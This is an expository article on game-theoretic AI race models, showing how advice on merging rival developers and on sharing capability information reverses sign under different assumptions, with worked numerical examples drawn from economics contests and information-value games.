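# How Policy Conclusions of AI Race Models Change Sign When Assumptions Change

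## The first AI race model and what a sign reversal is

AI race models are small mathematical games in which developers or states compete to build a powerful AI system and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each player chooses how careful to be. These choices determine who finishes first and how likely a catastrophe is, and the modeller works out which choices self-interested players would make. Economists have analysed patent races in a similar way since the 1970s, but the AI models add a disaster that harms the losers as well as the winner. Researchers use the models to give advice, for instance that merging rival projects lowers the danger, or that teams should keep their progress secret. After a modest change to the game, the same kind of reasoning reverses some of this advice.

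*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later authors modify. It first appeared as a short technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, so many papers cite it under that year. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the first formal account of a race to the bottom on the way to superintelligence.

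### The game

Each of n teams has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building the technology before it gives up any safety. Capabilities are independent, and every value between 0 and a maximum μ is equally likely. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, which depends only on the winner's precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful winner receives 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team whose rival succeeds receives 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, at which a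 rival's success is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

The parameter μ is the width of the range of team capabilities, and the larger it is, the less cutting corners helps a team win. Dropping every precaution adds exactly one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, that point is a tenth of the range, and capability mostly decides the race. If μ is 0.5, the point is twice the range, so a team without precautions beats any fully cautious rival, however capable.

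To predict what the teams do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care more about company than coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left would sit alone. If each friend sits at their own favourite, either would do better by joining the other, so that is not an equilibrium. A game can thus have several equilibria, with nothing in the definition to determine which one occurs, and the players may not like the result.

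### Three equilibria

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the no-information case, no team knows any capability, including its own. They thought this was close to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their staff and budgets but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. To derive the result, they find the point at which a team would no longer want to reduce its precautions slightly further.

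1. Suppose that all teams choose the same s. They are then in identical positions, and each wins with probability 1/n.
2. One team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. It now overtakes its best rival in those cases where the rival was ahead by less than ε. The probability of such a near miss is ε/μ, whatever the number of rivals (terms in ε² are small enough to ignore).
3. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each race it turns from a loss into a win brings it es. The expected gain is εes/μ.
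4. The cost falls on the races it would have won anyway. Those make up 1/n of the total, and in each of them success is now less likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
5. In equilibrium gain and cost cancel: es/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose s = 1 and the disaster risk is zero. If μ is smaller, the risk is 1 − μ/(en). For example, two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 choose s = 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster. This risk rises with the number of teams because an extra rival doesn't change a team's gain from cutting corners, but it lowers the chance that the team's own AI is the one that goes wrong, so the team loses less by being careless.

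With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x, and can now match its precautions to it. Balancing gains against losses as before gives the condition es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a limit of 1. Stronger teams take more precautions and still win. The danger comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if all the other teams are weak too.

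Under public information, every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap Δ between its capability and the runner-up's. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the leader's equilibrium safety, again capped at 1. The leader therefore takes full precautions only when its lead Δ is at least e.

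*Racing to the Precipice* does not give the runner-up's choice of safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a limit of a more general two-player model and find that the runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. Neither team can gain by changing its choice, as an example shows. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 and enmity e is 0.5. The leader then chooses safety 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2, so both score 0.4, and in this equilibrium the more capable team wins the tie. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, it would lose to a team with safety 0.2, and its payoff would drop from 0.4 to 0.1. If it lowered its safety, it would still win, but with more risk. The runner-up receives 0.2 by losing and could get no more than that by cutting its safety further to win.

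Averaged over all possible capabilities, the results are as follows.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk at low μ | Disaster risk at high μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], if μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

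Under public information at low μ, the risk is one minus the ratio of the leader's average lead to enmity. With n uniform draws, the best leads the second best by μ/(n + 1) on average. At high μ, the risk falls faster with μ under private information than under public information. This is because a race under private information is dangerous only if every team is weak, and the probability of that shrinks like 1/μⁿ. Under public information, one rival close to the leader is enough to make the race dangerous, and the probability of that shrinks only like 1/μ.

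### What the authors concluded

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that risk falls as capability matters more relative to corner-cutting, and rises with enmity, the number of teams, and information. They call the first three results intuitive and the last one surprising. The practical suggestions that follow are to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking gives little advantage, build trust between groups, and encourage teams to merge.

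The paper words its conclusions more carefully in some places than in others. The abstract says that extra teams and extra enmity "can" increase the danger, and the conclusion recommends fewer teams "in most situations". The exception is when teams have private information. An extra team then raises the risk when μ is low, but "at higher capability, the effect is reversed". The paper therefore leaves open that dividing a team could help, though apparently only in very specific situations.

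The abstract overstates the results on information. It says the danger increases "the more teams know about each others' capabilities (and about their own)". The calculations support the claim that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information, but not the claim that public information is always more dangerous than private. When μ and enmity are both low, public information can be safer. The paper reports this and recommends more sharing in that case and more secrecy at higher capability or enmity, though it warns that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

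### Changes of size and changes of sign

Each of these conclusions is a comparative static, a statement about how a model's outcome changes when one parameter changes and the players adjust. It compares the equilibria before and after the change and leaves out the path between them. In the no-information case with μ below en, one more team raises the disaster risk by μ/[en(n + 1)]. This quantity is positive for all permitted parameter values, so the comparative static for the number of teams is positive in this case. A sign reversal occurs when a comparative static is positive under one set of assumptions and negative under another.

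Many amendments to a model change the size of an effect but not its sign. In the formula above, for example, doubling enmity halves the extra risk from one more team, but that risk remains positive. Bova and colleagues add a Windfall Clause, a promise by firms to donate a share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. Losers mind a rival's victory less when part of the prize goes to causes they value, so the clause has exactly the same effect as lower enmity. If firms pledge half the prize and regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as disaster, effective enmity falls to 62.5 per cent of its old value. In the public-information case they analyse, every team becomes safer, but an additional competitor still raises the risk. The advice on whether to encourage a new entrant therefore stays the same, although the amount at stake changes.

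A reversal can occur within a single model when the value of a parameter changes. In the private-information case above, adding rivals has two opposing effects. Every team of a given capability takes fewer precautions, but the winner is also more likely to be a highly capable team, and such teams take more precautions. Which effect is larger depends on μ. In principle, a policymaker could find out which is larger by measuring how much cutting corners helps a team win.

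Reversals between models are harder to settle because they come from differences in structure, which measuring μ cannot resolve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that divide their computing power between capability research and other uses. If the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories, each additional laboratory makes the others race harder. If every laboratory adds a fixed hazard, research shares can fall as laboratories join, though total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases. The effect of competition on each laboratory's effort can therefore change sign even when its effect on total risk does not, so anyone who claims that "competition makes things worse" has to specify which effect they mean.

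### Five kinds of assumption

The amendments that produce reversals fall into five kinds, and *Racing to the Precipice* takes a definite position on each.

*Payoffs* cover what each ending is worth and how choices lead to it. Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning at 1 and let the harm C from losing control of a superintelligence exceed it. This change is equivalent to lowering enmity in the 2013 model. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and catastrophe is worth −C. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C changes nobody's preferences and gives the 2013 payoffs with enmity W/(1 + C), which falls as C rises. The available choices probably matter more. The two states in Roussel and colleagues' model can only pause, with s = 1, or race, with s = 0.85, and for some parameter values both pausing together and racing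 together are stable. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead change how the winner is determined. They object that the highest score always wins in the 2013 model, and they give the weaker side some chance of victory.

The 2013 model is also largely symmetric. All teams have the same level of enmity, draw their capabilities from the same range, and follow the same rule when they do not know their rivals' capabilities. Once one player is known to be the leader, its interests can differ from the laggard's. Roussel and colleagues find cases in which the leader pauses while the laggard races.

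*Timing* is the assumption that Armstrong and colleagues most clearly flag as a simplification. They informally describe teams gradually lowering their precautions in response to one another, but in the mathematics each team chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment, so each can respond to what the other has done.

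The *risk function* specifies how much danger the developers' behaviour creates. In the 2013 model, danger depends only on the winner's safety level, not on the speed of development or the time spent with a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. In such races, both sides take fewer precautions when neither knows its own or the other's capability, because each side's safety efforts partly protect the other. In Fudenberg and Koh, danger accumulates for as long as the most advanced system is above a slowly rising safety threshold, and a pause does not remove the danger at once.

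The last kind is the *solution concept*, the definition of what counts as a stable outcome. Armstrong and colleagues use Nash equilibrium, adapted in the private case to players who hold beliefs about capabilities they cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh mostly use Markov perfect equilibrium, in which firms react only to current capabilities and current safety. They then widen the analysis to subgame perfect equilibria, in which firms may also react to past conduct, so the threat of a future race can sustain restraint now. Under Markov perfect equilibrium, they find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, so a small change in a parameter has no single predicted effect without a rule of equilibrium selection, which determines which of the two the firms will play.

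## Does adding competitors raise the risk?

Encouraging rival AI projects to merge lowers the risk of disaster only if each additional competitor raises it. The exception that Armstrong and colleagues noted, for private information at high μ, is easiest to see in a numerical example.

### Two teams and five teams in the first model

Under private information, a team takes full precautions once its capability reaches en − e + 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If e is 0.5, this threshold is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five.

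Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, so μ = 1. Then even the best possible team is below the threshold, and the disaster risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

- Two teams: 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.56
- Five teams: 1 − 5/(6 × 3) ≈ 0.72

If capabilities range from 0 to 6 instead, many teams are above the threshold, and the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ].

- Two teams: 1.5²/(3 × 6²) ≈ 0.021
- Five teams: 3⁵/(6 × 6⁵) ≈ 0.005

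Five teams are therefore more dangerous than two at μ = 1 and safer at μ = 6. When μ is above 3, the risk is 0.75/μ² with two teams and 40.5/μ⁵ with five. The two risks are equal when μ³ = 54, or μ ≈ 3.78, where both are about 5 per cent.

The reversal happens because a weak winner is rarer among many teams. At μ = 6, a team in the two-team race cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5, which is true of a quarter of teams. In the five-team race the cut-off is 3, so half of teams cut corners. The most capable team wins, so the winner cuts corners only if every team is below the cut-off. The probability of this is (1/4)² = 1/16 with two teams and (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 with five. When it does happen, the winner's AI fails one time in three with two teams but one time in six with five, because the best of five weak teams tends to be closer to the cut-off than the better of two. Multiplying the two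 probabilities for each race gives an overall risk of 1/48 with two teams and 1/192 with five, which match the earlier figures of 0.021 and 0.005.

Even when μ and e are known, whether another team raises or lowers the risk also depends on how many there are already. At μ = 6 the risk falls until there are five teams, then climbs to 3.8 per cent with ten and 46 per cent with twenty. Each new team raises the capability a team needs before it takes full precautions, and from the twelfth team onwards even the most capable team possible falls short. At μ = 3, a third team lowers the risk from 8.3 to 7.4 per cent, but a fourth raises it to 9.6 per cent.

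With enmity at e = 0.5, having five teams instead of two raises risk by as much as 27 percentage points when μ is low, but lowers it by at most 1.7 points when μ is high. A policymaker who is unsure of μ therefore has some reason to prefer two teams, unless they are fairly confident that μ is large. Higher enmity strengthens this reason, because at e = 1 five teams are less risky than two only when μ is above about 7.3.

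The exception also disappears if the teams can see each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore add that splitting a team would help only if the separated parts did not remember each other's capabilities.

### Effort per competitor and total effort

In the 2013 model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. If the losers' work is dangerous too, the risk depends on the total amount of work all the competitors do, which can move in the opposite direction from the amount each one does. The standard example in economics is the contest Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) describes it as a model of lobbying in which spending directly affects a contestant's probability of winning a political prize.

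In the simplest version, n identical contestants compete for a prize worth V. Each spends x, which it never gets back, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending X. One more unit of spending raises that chance by (X − x)/X², so it is worth V(X − x)/X² to the contestant. In equilibrium this equals the unit's cost, which is 1. Setting X = nx gives x = (n − 1)V/n² for each contestant and (n − 1)V/n in total. For a prize of 100, the amounts are as follows.

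| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |

Suppose effort here means haste, and haste is dangerous. Going from two contestants to ten makes the world safer if only the winner's haste can cause a disaster, but more dangerous if everyone's haste adds to the danger. The players behave identically in both cases, so the risk function alone determines whether adding contestants raises or lowers the risk.

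In Tullock's contest, each contestant's effort falls as contestants are added, whereas in the no-information case of the 2013 model, each team becomes more careless as rivals join. The results differ because Tullock's contestants lose their spending whether or not they win, so a lower chance of winning makes effort less worthwhile. In the 2013 model, carelessness harms a team only if that team wins. Real developers probably face both kinds of loss. Money spent on a faster training run is gone in any case, while an unsafe product damages a company only if the company releases it. Results on the effect of adding firms differ across patent race models for a closely related reason.

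### Removing the strongest competitor

When contestants differ, the effect also depends on which one enters or leaves. The clearest example comes from the all-pay auction, in which every contestant pays its bid and the highest bid wins. This contest is as decisive as possible, meaning that even a tiny lead in performance guarantees victory, whereas in Tullock's contest it only makes victory slightly more likely.

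In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) used the all-pay auction to study a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists. Their finding, called the exclusion principle, is that the politician may collect more by excluding some lobbyists, particularly those who value the prize most.

Suppose that three contestants bid effort for a prize that they value at 100, 40 and 38. None will bid more than the prize is worth to it, so the strongest never needs to bid above 40. In equilibrium, the strongest picks a bid at random between 0 and 40, which averages 20. The second bids nothing 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a bid in the same way, so its average is 8. The third stays out, and total effort averages 28. If the strongest leaves, the other two are almost evenly matched and bid hard against each other. Their bids average 19 and about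 18, which raises average total effort to about 37.

The politician wants more effort, but a regulator who worries about haste wants less. This example gives the regulator reason to worry that removing a dominant developer could lead the others to race harder. Removing the third contestant instead would change nothing. Both removals reduce the number of competitors from three to two, so the number alone does not predict the effect.

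The exclusion result does not carry over to Tullock's contest. If all n contestants take part, total effort is n − 1 divided by the sum of 1/v, where v is each contestant's valuation. With the same three valuations, total effort is 32.6, and removing the strongest contestant lowers it to 19.5. An underdog in this contest always has some chance, so a favourite discourages its rivals less, and the favourite's own spending makes up most of the total. According to *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a 1994 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, the exclusion result also depends critically on an assumption about the politician, and Baye and colleagues' formula applies when everyone knows everyone's valuation.

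### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

"More competitors" can mean that one company splits in two, or that a new company arrives with its own staff and computers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses the first case, fragmentation, with the industry's total resources held fixed. Firms in the model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the probability of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

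In this model, fragmentation raises both the industry's total speed and the probability of doom once somebody reaches AGI. A firm with no rivals has nobody to outpace. When several firms share the same resources, each has a reason to put a larger part of its share into speed. Suppose that a single firm with 100 units spends 40 on speed and 60 on safety. If two successor firms with 50 units each spend 30 on speed, the industry's speed spending rises to 60 and its safety spending falls to 40, although nobody has bought a single extra chip. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

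Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Firms in smaller markets expect to gain from achieving AGI, but firms in larger ones expect to lose from it and race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt even a firm that had left the market.

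A small example shows why leaving the race does not help. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 40 if doom occurs. Whoever finishes first causes doom with probability 0.3. The expected value of winning is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so a firm with no rivals would stop. But if a rival wins, a firm has an expected value of −12, so it would rather win itself. All the firms would prefer that nobody finished, but none of them can bring this about by withdrawing.

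These results favour consolidation, but with qualifications. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and the effect of giving each firm more resources changes sign at the critical market size. They also find that adding a competitor can lower the risk if the newcomer has different aims. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

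### Adding laboratories with their own computers

Gan examines the other meaning of "more competitors", in which each new laboratory brings its own computing power. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The laboratory uses 5 per cent of it for safety research, a constant share of its choice for capability research, and the rest for serving customers.

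Danger comes from state risk, which accrues for each month a capability level is in use, and transition risk, which accrues for each step to a higher level. Both shrink as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the 5 per cent share cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slower capability research therefore lets a laboratory reach each level with more safety knowledge, but it also means more months of exposure to state risk.

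A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's payoff. If there is no catastrophe, each laboratory keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. A one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5, so arriving first helps but does not guarantee the prize.

Each laboratory compares the danger that a month's delay would remove with what the delay would cost it. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the amount by which H would fall if all N laboratories slowed down by a month. In the main version of the model, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many laboratories there are. A laboratory that slows down alone therefore removes only V/N. Its cost has two parts. The first is r, the loss from receiving its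 payoff a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. The second is the loss of some of its chance at the prize, which comes to κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ is the contest's decisiveness (0.075 per month) and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Multiplying by N gives the condition for accepting another month of delay:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold for delay to be worthwhile, and it rises with each added laboratory. In Gan's main scenario, V is larger at higher research shares, so a higher threshold means faster research.

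| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth laboratory changes nothing in this version, because the fixed safety share already limits research to 95 per cent.

This result depends largely on holding the industry's total hazard constant. That assumption implies that when a fourth laboratory enters, the other three laboratories' systems each become less dangerous, so their owners have less reason to hold back. Gan uses it to isolate the strategic effect of an entrant, not to estimate physical risk. If the entrant trains its own system, it seems more natural to assume that the existing systems stay as dangerous as before.

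Gan therefore also considers a fixed hazard per laboratory, equal to a third of the three-laboratory total. The hurdle is then 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π, which is 7.5 per cent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. With many rivals, a laboratory's chance of the prize is so small that an extra month's lead adds little to it, so each new laboratory after the third leads the others to slow down slightly.

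Total risk still rises with the number of laboratories. Each laboratory faces the same hurdle whether there are two or five, so each chooses the same research share, but five produce two and a half times the cumulative hazard of two. As in Tullock's contest, the total grows even where individual effort falls. Gan finds that total risk increases with each added laboratory from one to five, but presents this as a numerical result for the chosen parameters, not as a theorem.

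These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of real catastrophe risk. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent probability come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three laboratories would choose a 50 per cent research share. The middle row of the table is therefore an input, and only the other rows are results. Those results are sensitive to κ, which nobody has measured. Halving κ while keeping three laboratories lowers the research share to 8 per cent and the catastrophe probability to 49 per cent, a slightly larger drop than removing a laboratory produces. If the takeoff instead takes 12 months at the 50 per cent research share and κ stays the same, three laboratories already race at the 95 per cent limit, so a fourth could not make them go faster.

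### Rivals as a reason to wait

In both of the 2026 models above, rivals give a firm a reason to hurry, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that they can also give it a reason to wait. The paper compares when competing firms deploy AI under safety risk with when firms that maximise their joint profit do so. If the advantage of going first is large, competition leads to premature deployment, and this becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. But a firm can also let a rival deploy first and learn from what happens, without taking the risk itself. When several firms reason this way, too few enter the market, and competition delays deployment.

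## How information can harm the players of a game

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that better-informed teams could run a more dangerous race. Economists already knew of games in which more information leaves every player worse off. Such games seem odd at first because more information cannot leave a person who decides alone worse off.

### Deciding alone

A prospector can keep a job that pays 2 or dig at one of two sites, only one of which holds gold. The sites are equally likely to be the right one. Digging at the right site pays 3 and digging at the wrong one loses 2, so digging at random pays 0.5 on average, and the prospector keeps the job. A free survey that reveals the right site raises her payoff from 2 to 3. An unreliable survey can't hurt her either. If it is right less than 80 per cent of the time, digging where it indicates pays less than 2 on average, so she ignores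 it and keeps the job.

The general proof applies to anyone who maximises expected utility, which means choosing the act with the highest average payoff, weighted by probability.

1. Let A be the act she would choose without the information, and let U be its expected payoff.
2. Whatever she learns, she can still choose A. If she always did so, her payoff would average U over all the possible findings, just as before.
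3. After each finding she chooses the act that is best in light of it, which is at least as good as A. Her average payoff is therefore at least U.

The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had published a forerunner in 1931. A related theorem by David Blackwell shows that if adding random noise to one source of information reproduces another, the noisier source is never better for any decision.

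Philosophers dispute how widely Good's theorem applies, even for a single person. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

In a game, step 2 can fail because it assumes that A is worth as much after she looks as before. If other people know that she has looked and change their behaviour, or if they learn something too, she can no longer get U by ignoring what she learned.

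### News that destroys insurance

Ada and Ben each own a field. Next year one field will yield 100 and the other nothing, and each field is equally likely to be the one that yields 100. Both farmers value an amount x at √x, so they would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100. Without a contract, each has an expected value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. If they agree in advance to split the crop, each is sure of 50, which is worth √50 ≈ 7.07.

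If a perfect forecast becomes public before the farmers sign, the lucky one has no reason to share, so one ends up with a utility of 10 and the other with 0. Before the forecast arrives, each therefore expects a utility of only 5, the same as from a certain income of 25. The forecast costs each of them the equivalent of half their insured income. It would do no harm if it came after they had signed a binding contract.

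Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, whose opening example is slightly different. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) supposes that everyone owns claims to 200 units of future corn if one state of the world occurs and 80 if the other does. A person who secretly learns that the first state is coming can sell the claims to the 80 units, which will pay nothing, at the old price and buy claims to about 133 more units in the first state. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and everyone keeps what they had. The news is worth nothing to the community, though individuals would spend resources to get it first.

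Hirshleifer then lets people invest some of today's corn to grow more in one state or the other. Public news then has positive value because people can use it to invest for the state that will occur. The same kind of announcement can thus be harmful, useless or helpful, depending on whether people could otherwise have insured each other and whether they can still change what they produce.

### A game in which ignorance protects both players

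Information can also harm players when no insurance is involved. In one example, two players can each cooperate or attack. There are two kinds of attack, and only one works, depending on which of two equally likely states the world is in. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. A player who makes the right attack on a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. If both make the right attack, each gets 1. A player who makes the wrong attack gets −2 and does the other player no harm.

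If the rival always cooperates, the prospector gets these payoffs and gains an extra 1 from knowing the state. But in this game the rival can also attack, and the equilibrium payoffs depend on who knows the state.

| Who knows the state | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Only player 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When neither player knows the state, a guessed attack earns at most 0.5 on average, while cooperating earns 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a rival who guesses. Both therefore cooperate. A player who knows the state does better by attacking whatever the other does, earning 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. When both know the state, both attack, and each earns 1, half of what they earned when neither knew.

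Each player still gains from learning the state, which raises their payoff from 2 to 3 if the rival is ignorant and from 0 to 1 if the rival is informed. Both would gain from an agreement to stay ignorant, but each would want to break it, so they would need a way to check that neither had learned the state.

### Having information and being known to have it

In the attack game, player 1 earns 3 as the only informed player, even if player 2 knows that player 1 is informed. In the farming example, Ada's payoff from seeing the forecast depends on whether Ben knows she has seen it. Suppose that only Ada sees the forecast and Ben doesn't know. She refuses the contract when her own field will bear the crop and signs when it won't. Her expected payoff is (10 + 7.07)/2 ≈ 8.54, which is higher than if she were insured without the forecast. If Ben knows she has seen it, he realises she will sign only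 when the contract takes from him. He refuses, and her expected payoff falls to 5.

The game theorist Olivier Gossner distinguishes having information from being known to have it. Neyman (1991) makes a closely related argument in *The positive value of information*. He objects that the usual demonstrations of harm compare equilibria of two different games. If the informed and uninformed situations are instead parts of one larger game, a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information improves.

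The farmers' example shows why. Suppose that Ben knows only the probability that Ada has seen the forecast, and that an equal split is the only contract on offer. He signs if this probability is below about 59 per cent, and Ada then expects 8.54 if she has seen the forecast and 7.07 if she hasn't. Above 59 per cent he refuses, and she expects 5 either way. Ben cannot react to whether she looked, so step 2 of Good's proof holds again. Ada is harmed when the probability Ben assigns to her having looked rises past the threshold. Neyman's result therefore does not rule out harm to someone whose access to information is public, or whose rivals receive the same information.

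### When more information is safe

*Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information. In these games, only one combination of payoffs is Pareto optimal under the fuller information, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. That combination gives every player the most they could get. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium payoff, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. The condition always holds when one person decides alone, so Blackwell's comparison is a special case.

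The attack game fails the condition because a successful attacker prefers getting 3 while its rival gets 0 to both getting 2. If the right attack on a cooperator gave the attacker 1.5 instead of 3, the condition would hold, and informed players could cooperate in equilibrium. But they could also end up attacking each other, because a player whose rival attacks gets 1 by attacking and 0 by cooperating. Uninformed players would not face that danger. The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but the players may need a way to select it.

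Scarsini and colleagues also show that their condition is necessary in a limited sense. For any set of feasible payoffs (of a standard geometric shape) with more than one Pareto-optimal point, there is a game with those payoffs in which a player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. The possible payoffs alone are therefore not enough to rule out harm, though information need not be harmful whenever interests conflict.

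### Central bank announcements

A single model from monetary economics can yield opposite policy advice. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) ask whether more precise public announcements make people better off. Each member of a large population chooses a number and wants it to be close to an unknown quantity θ, such as the true state of the economy. Everyone sees the same public signal of θ, and each person also sees a private signal. The errors in these signals are independent. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, written α for the public signal and β for each private signal.

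People also want their choices to be close to others' choices, and the weight they place on this aim is r, a number between 0 and 1. Keynes compared financial markets to a beauty contest in which entrants try to pick the faces that other entrants will pick. In the model, one person's gain from guessing the others' choices is another's loss. Social welfare therefore depends only on how far, on average, people's choices are from θ.

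Since everyone sees the announcement, it is a better guide to other people's choices than a private signal of the same precision. People therefore give it a weight of α/[α + (1 − r)β], when its precision alone would justify only α/(α + β). The average squared error is

[α + (1 − r)²β]/[α + (1 − r)β]².

A more precise announcement contains less error, but people also rely on it more and let their private knowledge go to waste. Differentiating the formula shows that extra public precision lowers welfare exactly when

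α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

Morris and Shin concluded that when the private sector is already well informed, officials should withhold information unless it is very precise. *The Economist* reported the result under the headline "It's not always good to talk".

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same inequality. Its right-hand side is positive only if r is between 1/2 and 1, and it peaks at 1/8 when r = 3/4. A small increase in transparency can therefore do harm only if the announcement is less than one eighth as precise as a single person's private signal. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely because central banks spend far more on data and analysis than any private individual. The following figures use r = 3/4, the value most favourable to the original warning, and β = 1.

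| Public precision, α | Weight on the announcement | Weight its precision justifies | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

People overreact to the announcement in every row after the first, but by the last row it is precise enough to help them anyway. The table also shows that improving an announcement and making one are different decisions. Once α passes 1/8, every improvement helps, but silence is still better until α reaches 1/2. In general, the announcement is better than silence when α exceeds β(2r − 1).

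In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accept Svensson's conclusions but point out that this threshold can be high. If r is 0.95, extra precision does harm only when α/β is below 4.5 per cent, but an announcement must be 90 per cent as precise as a private signal to be better than none. Svensson had already argued in his comment that complete silence is unrealistic because some public information always exists.

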